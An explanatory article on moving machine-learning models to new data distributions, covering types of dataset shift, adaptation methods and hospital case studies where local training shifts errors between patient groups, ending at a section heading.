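# Transfer learning and risk when a model is moved to a different data distribution

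## What does it mean to move a model to a different data distribution?

Transfer learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers adapt a model trained on one body of data for use on another. Its main attraction is that it requires less labelled data (examples to which someone has attached the correct answer), which is slow and expensive to produce. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) lists lower dependence on data and on labels among transfer learning's advantages over traditional machine learning.

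The new setting rarely looks like the old one, and models often do badly on examples that differ much from their training data. *Target Consistency for Domain Adaptation* (Ouali, Bouvier and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a significant obstacle to safe deployment. A common response is to train the model further on data from the new setting. This may lower the risk, but it may also lower the risk in one place and raise it in another. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some terminology.

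Take a university hospital that trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using several years of its own images, each with a radiologist's diagnosis. A district hospital then wants the same model for its own patients. The university hospital is the source domain, the setting whose data first trained the model. The district hospital is the target domain, the setting where doctors will use it. What differs between them is the distribution: how often each kind of input (here an image plus the patient's age) and each correct answer (pneumonia or no pneumonia) occurs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SWAT*, write a domain in the standard way, as a joint probability with two factors:

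$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

*X* is the input, here a patient's age and image, and *Y* is the answer, whether the patient has pneumonia. Their joint probability is the product of *P(X)*, how often each kind of patient appears, and *P(Y | X)*, how likely pneumonia is given the age and image. It is also the product of *P(Y)*, how common pneumonia is, and *P(X | Y)*, how ages and images are distributed among patients with and without pneumonia.

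### How the two hospitals can differ

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, *P(X)*, while *P(Y | X)* stays the same. Suppose 20% of the university hospital's patients are over 70, compared with 60% at the district hospital (the figures in these examples are invented). At both hospitals, patients over 70 have a 30% chance of pneumonia and younger patients have a 10% chance, so *P(Y | X)* does not change. If the model gets 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones wrong, its error rate rises from 7% at the university hospital to 11% at the district hospital, purely because the mix of patients has changed.

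The engineers can correct for this by retraining on the source data and counting each older patient three times (60% divided by 20%) and each younger one half a time (40% divided by 80%), so that the weighted data match the target. But Ouali and colleagues point out that with images or text, the two domains rarely overlap enough to compute the weights. Similarly, if the university hospital had never treated anyone over 70, its data would contain no patients of that age to reweight.

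Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while sick people and healthy people each look the same as before. Suppose 20% of the university hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, because its doctors scan only people they already suspect of having it, while the district hospital screens widely and finds 2%. At both hospitals the model catches 90% of true cases (its recall, or sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, so its overall error rate is 10% at both. But out of 1,000 patients, the university hospital gets 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so about 69% of its alarms are correct. The district hospital gets 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so less than 16% are correct.

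Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and answers. For example, at the university hospital, 70 of every 100 patients whose X-rays show a certain faint shadow have pneumonia. The district hospital serves a mining town, where most such shadows are old scars from dust, and only 30 of every 100 patients with the shadow have pneumonia. A model that answers "pneumonia" whenever it sees the shadow is wrong for 30 of every 100 such patients at the first hospital and 70 at the second, even though nobody could tell the images apart.

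Real moves mix all of these shifts, and some are harder to detect than others. The district hospital can detect an older patient population from unlabelled records. It can also estimate a lower rate of disease from the model's outputs, provided that sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. Concept shift can be undetectable in unlabelled data, because the images may be identical, so someone has to find out what the patients actually had.

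### Ways to adapt the model

The easiest option is to move the decision threshold and leave the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. A diagnostic model usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital picks the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Moving the threshold takes a modest set of labelled target cases or, under pure label shift, just a good estimate of how common the disease now is. In the label-shift example above, Bayes' rule shows that a score that correctly indicated a 50% chance of pneumonia at the university hospital corresponds to a chance of about 7.5% at the district hospital.

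A new threshold lets the hospital trade missed cases for false alarms, but it cannot make the model better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, does not change.

Linear probing, also known as fixed-feature transfer, goes one step further. Engineers train only the last layer of the network on labelled target data and keep the rest fixed. ResNet-50, a common image network, has roughly 23 million weights below its last layer, while a last layer for two answers has about 4,000, so a few hundred labelled X-rays may be enough to fit it. However, the new last layer can use only the old features. If the fixed layers discard a detail that matters in the mining town, the last layer cannot recover it. A bias built into the fixed layers may well survive the move too, which researchers call bias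 transfer.

In full fine-tuning, engineers continue to train all of the pretrained weights on labelled target data. Pretrained weights have already been set by an earlier round of training, usually on a much larger body of data. Full fine-tuning generally needs more labels than linear probing, but it can pick up local patterns that a new last layer would miss. It can also overwrite things the model used to do well, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang and Shu, 2022) lists how to adapt a model without catastrophic forgetting as an open question.

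Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data, so it can be used when the district hospital has thousands of X-rays but no diagnoses attached. The best-known version splits the network into a part that turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a part that turns the representation into a diagnosis. Engineers then add a domain discriminator, which they train to predict from the representation alone which hospital an image came from. They train the first part of the network to make those predictions worse while keeping the diagnoses correct on the labelled source images. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, engineers hope that a classifier that works on one hospital's representations will work on the other's. The training can change every weight in the network.

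Matching representations across domains often improves accuracy. Ouali and colleagues report results on Office-31, a benchmark of 4,652 pictures of objects in 31 categories, taken from Amazon listings, webcams and digital cameras. Average accuracy in a new domain was 76.1% without adaptation, 82.2% with the discriminator method just described and 89.6% with their own refinement. But matching can also group objects from different categories. In one of their examples, a pen's representation falls among those of mugs because the pen is black and stands upright. They could compute these accuracies only because the benchmark includes target labels, which the district hospital lacks.

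When the gap between domains is wide, aligning them in one step can cause negative transfer, where using the source data or model gives a worse result on the target domain than not using it. Wang and colleagues instead move the model gradually through a series of unlabelled intermediate domains. In a test where the target domain was handwritten digits rotated by 45 degrees, their method reached 96.7% accuracy with four intermediate angles, while the direct methods they compared reached at most 51.6%.

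The method assumes that each step is small and that the relation between inputs and answers never changes. The second assumption excludes concept shift by definition, so the method would not apply to the mining town, however many intermediate hospitals one could find.

Finally, some systems adapt during use by updating on the unlabelled inputs they receive, usually without needing source data. A common version adjusts only the layers that rescale signals inside the network, for example to suit the brightness and contrast of a new scanner. The changes are small but continual, so within days the model reading a hospital's X-rays may differ from the one the hospital checked.

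### Average error and harm to people

The word "risk" causes a good deal of confusion here. In the technical literature, the "target risk" of a model *h* is a mathematical average:

$$\varepsilon^t(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{target}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

Expected loss is the model's average penalty over cases drawn from the target domain, where the loss function *ℓ* sets the penalty for each error. From here on, "risk" has only its ordinary meaning, the chance and size of harm to people. A model that makes fewer mistakes usually hurts fewer people, but lower expected loss does not always mean lower risk, even in simple cases.

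In the district hospital example, where 2% of patients have pneumonia, the model misses 2 cases and gives 98 false alarms per 1,000 scans, for 100 errors. The doctors are tired of false alarms, so they raise the threshold. Now the model gives 40 false alarms and misses 6 cases, for 46 errors. If the loss function counts every error alike, as accuracy does, expected loss has fallen by more than half. But the harm from missed cases has tripled, and total harm has risen if one untreated pneumonia is as bad as more than about 14 needless follow-up scans. Otherwise, total harm has fallen.

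Engineers sometimes weight the loss function so that more serious errors count for more. This fixes the problem of unequal errors, but average accuracy can still rise while accuracy on some categories falls. *Pareto Domain Adaptation* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model trained on labelled computer renderings has to recognise twelve kinds of object in real photographs. The discriminator method raises average accuracy from 52.4% to 57.4%, with gains on knives, skateboards and aeroplanes. But accuracy falls on five of the twelve categories. It drops from 81.0% to 51.9% on plants, from 79.7% to 65.1% on motorcycles and from 59.1% to 44.3% on cars, and slightly on people and trucks.

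The technique that Lv and colleagues propose reduces the problem. With it, the average reaches 82.4% and only cars end up below their starting point. These figures show errors moving between categories. They don't measure harm, since mislabelling a photograph of a plant hurts nobody. But a self-driving car also has to recognise motorcycles and people, and the same kind of error there could injure someone.

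An adaptation reduces risk if total harm falls and no important part of it rises. It shifts risk if some part rises while harm elsewhere falls, even if the total falls. A shift can be worth accepting, but the people who accept it should know they are doing so, and ideally so should the people who bear the increased risk.

The test's baseline should be the unadapted model's performance in the *target* domain, or having no model at all if that is the realistic alternative. The model's old performance in the source domain is of little use to the district hospital. What counts as "important" is also a judgement, since a loss of 0.7 points on trucks might be noise, but a loss of 29 points on plants is not.

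Fine-tuning could make the model worse at recognising rare conditions. If tuberculosis turns up in one X-ray in 5,000 at the district hospital, a fine-tuning set of 3,000 images may contain no cases, and nothing in the training would then preserve the model's ability to recognise it. The model could also get worse on some groups of people, such as children if it is tuned to a mostly elderly population.

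Harm can also shift to behaviours that nobody tests after the change. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model to summarise discharge letters will measure the quality of the summaries, but it may not check whether the model still refuses harmful requests and behaves as its developer intends, as its safety training taught it to. The harm can also affect other parties, such as a nearby clinic that has to do the follow-up scans, or the patients whose records were used as training data.

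### What researchers say about the danger

Impact statements are one place where researchers give their own views on this subject. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a section on the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, positive and negative. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2021 organisers replaced this requirement with a checklist that includes a question about whether authors discussed potential negative impacts.

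Ouali and colleagues end their 2020 paper with a statement of this kind. They write that adaptation is useful because industry seldom has much annotated data, and the method needs only labels from a related source and unlabelled data from the new setting, which are much cheaper. But they caution that deploying an adapted model "may be hazardous". Without labelled target data, engineers cannot run the usual checks to choose between versions of the model or pick its training settings, and they cannot monitor its performance once it is running. They also warn that adaptation could help people with bad intentions, for instance by combining harmless-looking data with security-camera footage for surveillance.

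The paper adds that its method eases the difficulty because it performs about equally well over a wide range of settings. This is somewhat reassuring, but the argument is partly circular, because the evidence for this stability comes from benchmarks with target labels. A hospital without labels would have to trust that the stability carries over to X-rays.

In 2021, Lv and colleagues wrote an appendix to their paper that mostly discusses money saved on annotation and jobs lost to automation. They also warn that when the system fails, people may wrongly continue to believe that its classifications are unbiased, for example in a domain without labels.

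The design of their method helps show why the worry is reasonable. It sets aside 10% of the target images to guide training, but these are unlabelled like the rest, so the method uses a score that is higher when each prediction is confident and the predictions vary across the group. A model that called every sick patient healthy and every healthy patient sick would get the same score as a correct one. The labelled source data make a complete swap unlikely, but a partial swap, confined to a few kinds of patient, seems harder to rule out.

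These statements record what informed people expected, but researchers wrote them under poor conditions. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements from the 2020 conference. The average length was 169 words, and about 10% effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, while words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by about two to one. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that counting words is a crude method. They also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the task. Ouali and colleagues' statement is much longer than average and more candid about what could go wrong, which suggests they took care, but it still contains expectations rather than measurements.

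Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. They conclude that researchers most likely wrote them near the end of their projects, since the texts look back on finished work. About 21% of the statements discussed robustness and reliability, and 24% discussed bias. Some researchers anticipated risk shift specifically. One team, writing about density-ratio methods (which include the reweighting of older and younger patients above), conceded that the technique might "introduce new biases when correcting for existing ones". Nanayakkara and colleagues also relay the doubt that computer scientists may lack the training to foresee ethical problems in their own work, and that the results could come closer to "speculative fiction".

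Neither analysis checked whether the predicted harm or benefit actually occurred. That would have required a different and much harder study. Even the narrower question of whether a model's knowledge will transfer to a new domain has no reliable measure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* listed measuring transferability as an open issue in 2019, and *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Yanru Wu, 2025) still calls reliable assessment a challenge.

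## Does training on local data make a model safer in its new setting?

Training on local data usually improves a model's average accuracy in its new setting. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared a model before and after local training, or compared a model from elsewhere with one trained on site. It is harder to say whether local training also makes the model safer, because most studies count errors and do not track what happened to patients afterwards.

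### Models moved without adaptation

The invented pneumonia model has a real counterpart. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and tested them on new images from both places and from a group of hospitals in Indiana. The Mount Sinai network had an AUROC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images. The NIH network scored 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Neither network did significantly worse on the Indiana images than on new images from where it was trained, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop would have been hard to detect.

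A network trained on images from both hospitals did about as well within each hospital as the networks trained on one hospital alone, scoring 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other. It scored 0.931 on a mixture of new images from the two, then fell to 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading because pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the NIH, so a model could have scored 0.861 just by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, whatever the lungs looked like.

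Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from the two main hospitals. They also built artificial training sets in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one of these hospitals as at the other. Training on these sets raised the score for detecting pneumonia in new images from the two hospitals, but not in images from Indiana. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals in the training data, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those two.

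The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the best-known case of a model that performed worse in a new setting. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released it in 2018 to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and still raised alarms for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alarms were for patients who had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, but that is a small benefit for nearly 7,000 alarms.

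Michigan and Epic report different figures partly because they define sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan evaluation therefore differed from Epic's both in its patients and in the definition of sepsis used to judge the model's predictions.

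The first Epic model's results varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. A hospital that read only the most favourable of these tests could have expected the model to be useful and then found that it didn't work on its own patients.

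A model can also lose accuracy at the institution that supplied its training data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. It scored 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021, the set its training data came from, and 0.67 on a set that ran until January 2022.

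Some models perform well in a new setting without training on local data. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (Sumsion, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses doctors' notes, diagnosis codes and medication lists to decide whether a patient has heart failure. When trained at one Boston hospital and tested at another without adaptation, the model had an AUROC of 0.927 in one direction and 0.968 in the other. A model trained on data from both hospitals also scored 0.968.

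This is probably because the task barely changes between hospitals. The strongest clues were phrases such as "CHF" (congestive heart failure), which mean the same thing in both places. The test may have slightly overstated how well the model transfers, since the researchers seem to have drawn their keywords from both hospitals' notes. Still, adaptation could improve little here, and a hospital in this position could reasonably use the model without adapting it.

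### A sepsis model with local training built in

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own past records before they switch it on. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all trained the new version on their own records. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's.

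It's unclear how much of the improvement came from local training, because Epic changed several things at once. It replaced a logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, with a model that combines many decision trees. It also revised the method in response to earlier criticism. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the new version performs without local training, because no site used it that way.

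Another difficulty is that doctors were already seeing the new alarms during the study. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. An alarm could therefore help cause a patient to be counted as a sepsis case, which would make the model's prediction count as correct. The effect was probably modest, since the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites and the old version had raised alarms there before.

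Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from doctors. They trained the new version on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used for training, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other common definitions. The model and the patients were the same, so the choice of definition alone can change the AUROC by 0.09, more than local training adds in some of the studies that follow.

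An overall AUROC can also make a model look better than it is. About 68% of the visits in Boston were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and most of them were presumably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among emergency patients whom the hospital admitted, the AUROC was 0.75. At a threshold that caught 82% of all cases, staff would have had to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

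The four health systems studied by Wong, Currey and colleagues also needed very different alarm thresholds to catch 60% of cases. The threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Local training had not made the scores comparable between hospitals, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

### How much of the gain comes from the threshold?

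A study of four NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England, makes it possible to separate the effect of a new threshold from the effect of new weights. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, trained a small neural network at each trust to detect COVID-19 from emergency patients' blood tests and vital signs. They then tested each network at the other three trusts in three forms: unchanged, with a new threshold chosen on local data, and with both fine-tuning on local data and a new threshold. They aimed for a sensitivity of 0.85 in every case.

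The table gives the average AUROC at each trust. Changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC, so one column covers both options without fine-tuning.

| Trust (COVID-19 cases in test set) | AUROC, not fine-tuned | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, trained only on local data | Sensitivity, as it came | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (2,012) | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.814 |
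| Portsmouth (384) | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| Birmingham (91) | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.861 |
| Bedfordshire (29) | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from setting a new threshold. In Portsmouth, an average network used unchanged would have missed about 126 of the 384 patients with COVID-19. A new threshold cut this to about 80, and fine-tuning cut it to about 76. In Oxford, the new threshold accounted for roughly four fifths of the improvement. In Birmingham, sensitivity was slightly lower after fine-tuning than with a new threshold alone, and in Bedfordshire nothing changed.

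The extra sensitivity comes with more false alarms, and Yang and colleagues say that whether this is acceptable depends on the clinical question. Fine-tuning improved the ranking of patients at all four trusts, raising AUROC by between 0.007 and 0.020, so it can offer a slightly better trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. But a hospital that can't retrain a network could get most of the extra sensitivity by changing the decision threshold.

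The networks trained only on local data had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned ones at three of the four trusts. This is not clear evidence of negative transfer, because Yang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned networks only half of the local training data, to imitate a hospital that has little, while the local networks had all of it. The confidence intervals also overlap. The exception was Bedfordshire, which had only 1,177 patients, and a model trained elsewhere plausibly helps most where local data are scarce. But the Bedfordshire test set had only 29 cases, so a single case changes the sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

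Whether the unadapted networks were dangerous depends on the alternative. The rapid lateral flow tests that Oxford was using caught about 57% of cases, and the unadapted networks caught a larger share on average at every trust. For a hospital with no local cases yet, using such a network may have been better than waiting for data, provided staff could handle the false alarms.

### When the average error falls

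Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-guided deep learning for gestational age prediction using fetal brain MRI*, tested a model that estimates the age of a fetus in days, whereas the NHS study sorted patients into two groups. They trained the model on 741 scans from Stanford, where its estimates were off by 6.7 days on average. They then tested it at three other US hospitals and one in Turkey, which used different scanners and settings.

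The researchers tested two versions of the model at the outside hospitals. The one-slice version, which looks at one image slice from each of three viewing angles, was off by an average of 9.2 to 16.0 days, depending on the hospital. The three-slice version, which looks at three slices from each angle, was off by 10.3 to 21.0 days. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on 20% of each hospital's scans and tested them on the other 80%. The average error fell at every hospital, by 0.7 to 4.1 days for the one-slice version and 0.5 to 4.6 days for the three-slice version. Even the better version at each hospital was still off by an average of 8.4 to 12.9 days, which is worse than at Stanford.

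This is good evidence that a small amount of local data can help, since the same model was tested before and after fine-tuning, on scans that weren't used to fine-tune it. However, the evidence is about the average error. At Stanford, the model increasingly underestimated the age of fetuses past about 34 weeks, partly because the training data contained few scans from late pregnancy. If a local set also had few late scans, fine-tuning could lower the average error while the error for late pregnancies stayed the same or grew. Doctors might use the model's estimate to judge whether a brain is developing on schedule, so an error confined to those weeks could matter more than reducing the average error by a day or two.

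### Better on average, worse on some cancers

*Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues, September 2026) shows errors moving in this way. It compares models at two Japanese hospitals, Sendai Open Hospital and Hirosaki University Hospital. The models sort growths in colonoscopy images into four classes: low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia, cancer that has grown a little way into the bowel wall, and cancer that has grown deeper. Dysplasia is abnormal tissue that may turn into cancer, and high-grade dysplasia is closer to doing so. A fifth class, background, covers tissue outside the growth.

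The hospitals' images differed even though their main models of endoscope were the same. About 21% of Sendai's images were highly magnified, compared with fewer than 1% of Hirosaki's. Sendai's rule for discarding poor images also failed to transfer, because it removed parts of Hirosaki's images in which an experienced doctor could clearly see a growth. After looking at the Hirosaki images, the researchers loosened the rule, which increased the number of usable image pieces showing growths from 39,859 to 50,064.

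They then measured how far apart the two hospitals' images still were. Their measure was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of data by asking whether items from different sets resemble each other as much as items from the same set do. Here each item is a list of 2,048 numbers that a Sendai model computes from a small square of an image, called a patch. A function *k* gives the similarity of two patches, from 1 if their numbers are identical down towards 0 if they are far apart. With *n* Sendai patches *x* and *n* Hirosaki patches *y*:

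$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} k(x_a,x_b) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} k(y_a,y_b) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} k(x_a,y_b)$$

This measure is the average similarity among the Sendai images, plus the average similarity among the Hirosaki images, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. It is zero if the two sets are the same. Nomiya and colleagues calculated it separately for each class. The looser rule for discarding images barely changed it. For cancer with shallow invasion, for example, it went from 0.188 to 0.185.

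The researchers applied three models from Sendai to all 142,878 Hirosaki patches and averaged the results. They also trained new models at Hirosaki. The table compares the recall of the Sendai and Hirosaki models.

| True class | Growths at Hirosaki | MMD² between hospitals | Recall, Sendai models | Recall, Hirosaki models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | – | 0.047 | 0.896 | 0.957 |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 257 | 0.095 | 0.204 | 0.654 |
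| High-grade dysplasia | 126 | 0.048 | 0.675 | 0.417 |
| Cancer, shallow invasion | 11 | 0.185 | 0.036 | 0.175 |
| Cancer, deep invasion | 8 | 0.147 | 0.301 | 0.160 |

Overall accuracy rose from 0.711 to 0.770, and balanced accuracy, which averages recall over the five classes so that each counts equally, rose from 0.422 to 0.473. But recall fell by more than a third for high-grade dysplasia and by nearly half for deeply invasive cancer. A hospital that looked only at the two accuracy figures would have missed these declines and approved the local model.

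MMD predicted fairly well where the Sendai models would struggle. They did best on the two classes with the lowest values and worst on the class with the highest. But MMD did not predict where local training would help, since recall rose for shallow cancer and fell for deep cancer, and both had high values. Those high values may also be partly due to chance. Patches from one growth tend to look alike, Hirosaki had only 11 shallow cancers and 8 deep ones, and two small groups of growths can differ a good deal even if the hospitals see the same kinds of patient.

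How bad the trade is depends on how much worse some errors are than others. The Sendai models made 10,579 errors on patches of high-grade dysplasia and deeply invasive cancer and 30,684 on everything else. The Hirosaki models made 16,381 and 16,467. Suppose that an error on either of those two classes costs *w* times as much as any other error. The total costs are then:

$$C_{\text{Sendai}} = 10{,}579\,w + 30{,}684$$

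$$C_{\text{Hirosaki}} = 16{,}381\,w + 16{,}467$$

The Hirosaki models make 5,802 more errors on the two serious classes and about 14,217 fewer elsewhere, so the weighted error totals are equal when *w*, the relative weight of a serious error, is 14,217 divided by 5,802, or about 2.45. The local models' total is about 20% lower if all errors count equally and about 18% higher if errors on the two serious classes count five times as much.

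This calculation singles out two classes because they got worse, a choice made after seeing the results. Sorting the errors by direction avoids this. The Hirosaki models gave a patch too mild a label 21,355 times and too severe a label 11,493 times, compared with 14,687 and 26,576 times for the Sendai models. On this count, local training is worse if an error on the mild side is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as one on the severe side, which is nearly the same result as before.

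It's hard to say what the right weight is. If doctors mistake deep cancer for something milder, they may remove only the visible growth when the patient needs surgery, which seems far worse than a false alarm over healthy tissue. But in more than half of their errors on high-grade dysplasia, the Hirosaki models called it low-grade. Doctors usually remove both kinds, so the harm might be no more than a follow-up appointment that comes too late.

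The hospital could perhaps recover some of the lost recall without new training data, by giving the serious classes more weight. The Sendai models labelled 37,396 patches high-grade dysplasia, about twice the true number of 19,126, while the Hirosaki models used the label 18,481 times. So part of the difference may come from how readily the models assign each label, as with the thresholds in the NHS study. Nomiya and colleagues did not test this adjustment.

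The study has important limits. It counts patches, while a doctor diagnoses a whole growth. The 142,878 patches overlap heavily and come from only 469 images of 402 growths. This matters most for deep cancer, where eight growths supplied an average of about 780 patches each. The fall in recall there amounts to about 874 patches, little more than one growth's worth, so it could be an accident of which eight patients the hospital treated. The fall for high-grade dysplasia is equivalent to about 32 of 126 growths, so it's much less likely to be a fluke.

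The Hirosaki figures also come from internal validation. The researchers split the growths into three groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other two. This keeps patches of one growth from appearing in both training and test data, but it doesn't show how the models would do on next year's patients. The training data in each round included only five or six examples of deep cancer on average.

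The Hirosaki models started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, rather than from the Sendai models. The study therefore compares a model trained elsewhere with one trained locally, and it can't show what would have happened if Hirosaki had fine-tuned Sendai's model. Sendai had 17 deep cancers and far more images of high-grade dysplasia, so a model that started there might have kept more of its recall on those classes, or fine-tuning might have erased what it had learned.

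This last limit matters less for a hospital that has to choose between the two models as they stand. Training locally would be a risk shift, because it would make the model better at recognising healthy tissue and low-grade growths but worse at recognising high-grade ones.

### Adapting without labels

All of these hospitals needed labels to train their local models, and those labels also made the losses visible. Nomiya and colleagues suggest that future work compare several adaptation methods that align the two hospitals' images or features, including the discriminator method.

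Simple adjustments based on unlabelled data are already common. In the NHS study, each trust rescaled its blood tests and vital signs using the averages and spread of its own patients. The figures for networks used "as they came" therefore include some local adjustment, and might have been different if the trusts had used the original hospital's scale. Hirosaki's looser rule for discarding images was also an adjustment to the target data that required no diagnoses. It saved thousands of usable patches but barely narrowed the gap between the two hospitals.

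The pneumonia study suggests a danger in going further and removing every difference between hospitals. Networks can recognise the hospital from an X-ray almost perfectly, so a discriminator would have a strong signal to use. But the hospitals also differ in how common pneumonia is, with the disease appearing in about 34% of images at Mount Sinai and 1% at the NIH. If training made the two sets of representations identical, the model would have to flag the same share of images at both. If it flagged 1%, it would miss nearly all of the pneumonia at Mount Sinai. If it flagged 34%, at least 33 of every 100 NIH images would be false alarms. Any share in between would produce both missed cases at Mount Sinai and false alarms at the NIH.

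The damage should be smaller in practice, because training rarely matches representations this exactly and also penalises wrong diagnoses on the labelled hospital's images. But that penalty applies only to the labelled hospital, so the errors would tend to affect patients at the hospital without labels.

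## Can theory guarantee that adaptation will help?

No theorem can guarantee that adaptation will help a hospital that has no labelled cases of its own, unless we assume something about the missing labels. A hospital with labelled cases can get a weaker guarantee, because it can combine them with source data in a way that keeps, up to a constant factor, the guarantee it would have had from its own data alone.

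### The bound behind domain adaptation

Much of the work on unsupervised domain adaptation rests on an upper bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed between 2007 and 2010. It applies to yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has pneumonia, with every mistake counted equally. Suppose engineers choose a model *h* from some set *H*, such as all the versions of a network that different weights would produce. In the form given by Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, the bound is:

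$$\varepsilon^t(h) \le \varepsilon^s(h) + d_H + \lambda_H$$

The left side is the model's error rate in the target domain, and the first term on the right is its error rate in the source domain. The other two terms are:

$$d_H = \max_{h,h' \in H} \big|P_s(h \neq h') - P_t(h \neq h')\big| \qquad \lambda_H = \min_{h \in H}\big[\varepsilon^s(h) + \varepsilon^t(h)\big]$$

The distance *d* is the largest difference, over all pairs of models, between how often the two models disagree at one hospital and how often they disagree at the other. Some versions of the bound halve this term because they define the distance as twice as large. The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates at the two hospitals for the single model that does best across both.

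The proof compares *h* with that best joint model, *h\**. In the target domain, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most *d* higher in the target domain than in the source domain, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If a model is wrong for 7% of source patients, *d* is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, then the model is wrong for at most 21% of target patients.

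Engineers can estimate the first term from labelled source data. They can also estimate the distance without any diagnoses, because it depends on how often two models agree about an image. But λ includes an error rate in the target domain, so they can't measure it without target labels.

Engineers usually assume that λ is small because a good radiologist could read X-rays from both hospitals. That is often reasonable, but it fails in the invented mining town, where the faint shadow no longer usually means pneumonia. Any answer a model gives for that shadow is wrong for 30% of these patients at one hospital and 70% at the other. The two error rates sum to 100%, so if a tenth of the patients at each hospital have the shadow, they alone add 0.10 to λ.

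The bound can also be too loose to be useful. The value of *d* is close to its maximum of 1 if *H* contains both a model that always gives the same answer and a network that recognises the hospital from an X-ray almost perfectly, like the one Zech and colleagues trained. The bound then can't rule out an error rate of 100%. Their pneumonia models did worse at the other hospital, but not nearly that badly.

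### Matching the domains can make things worse

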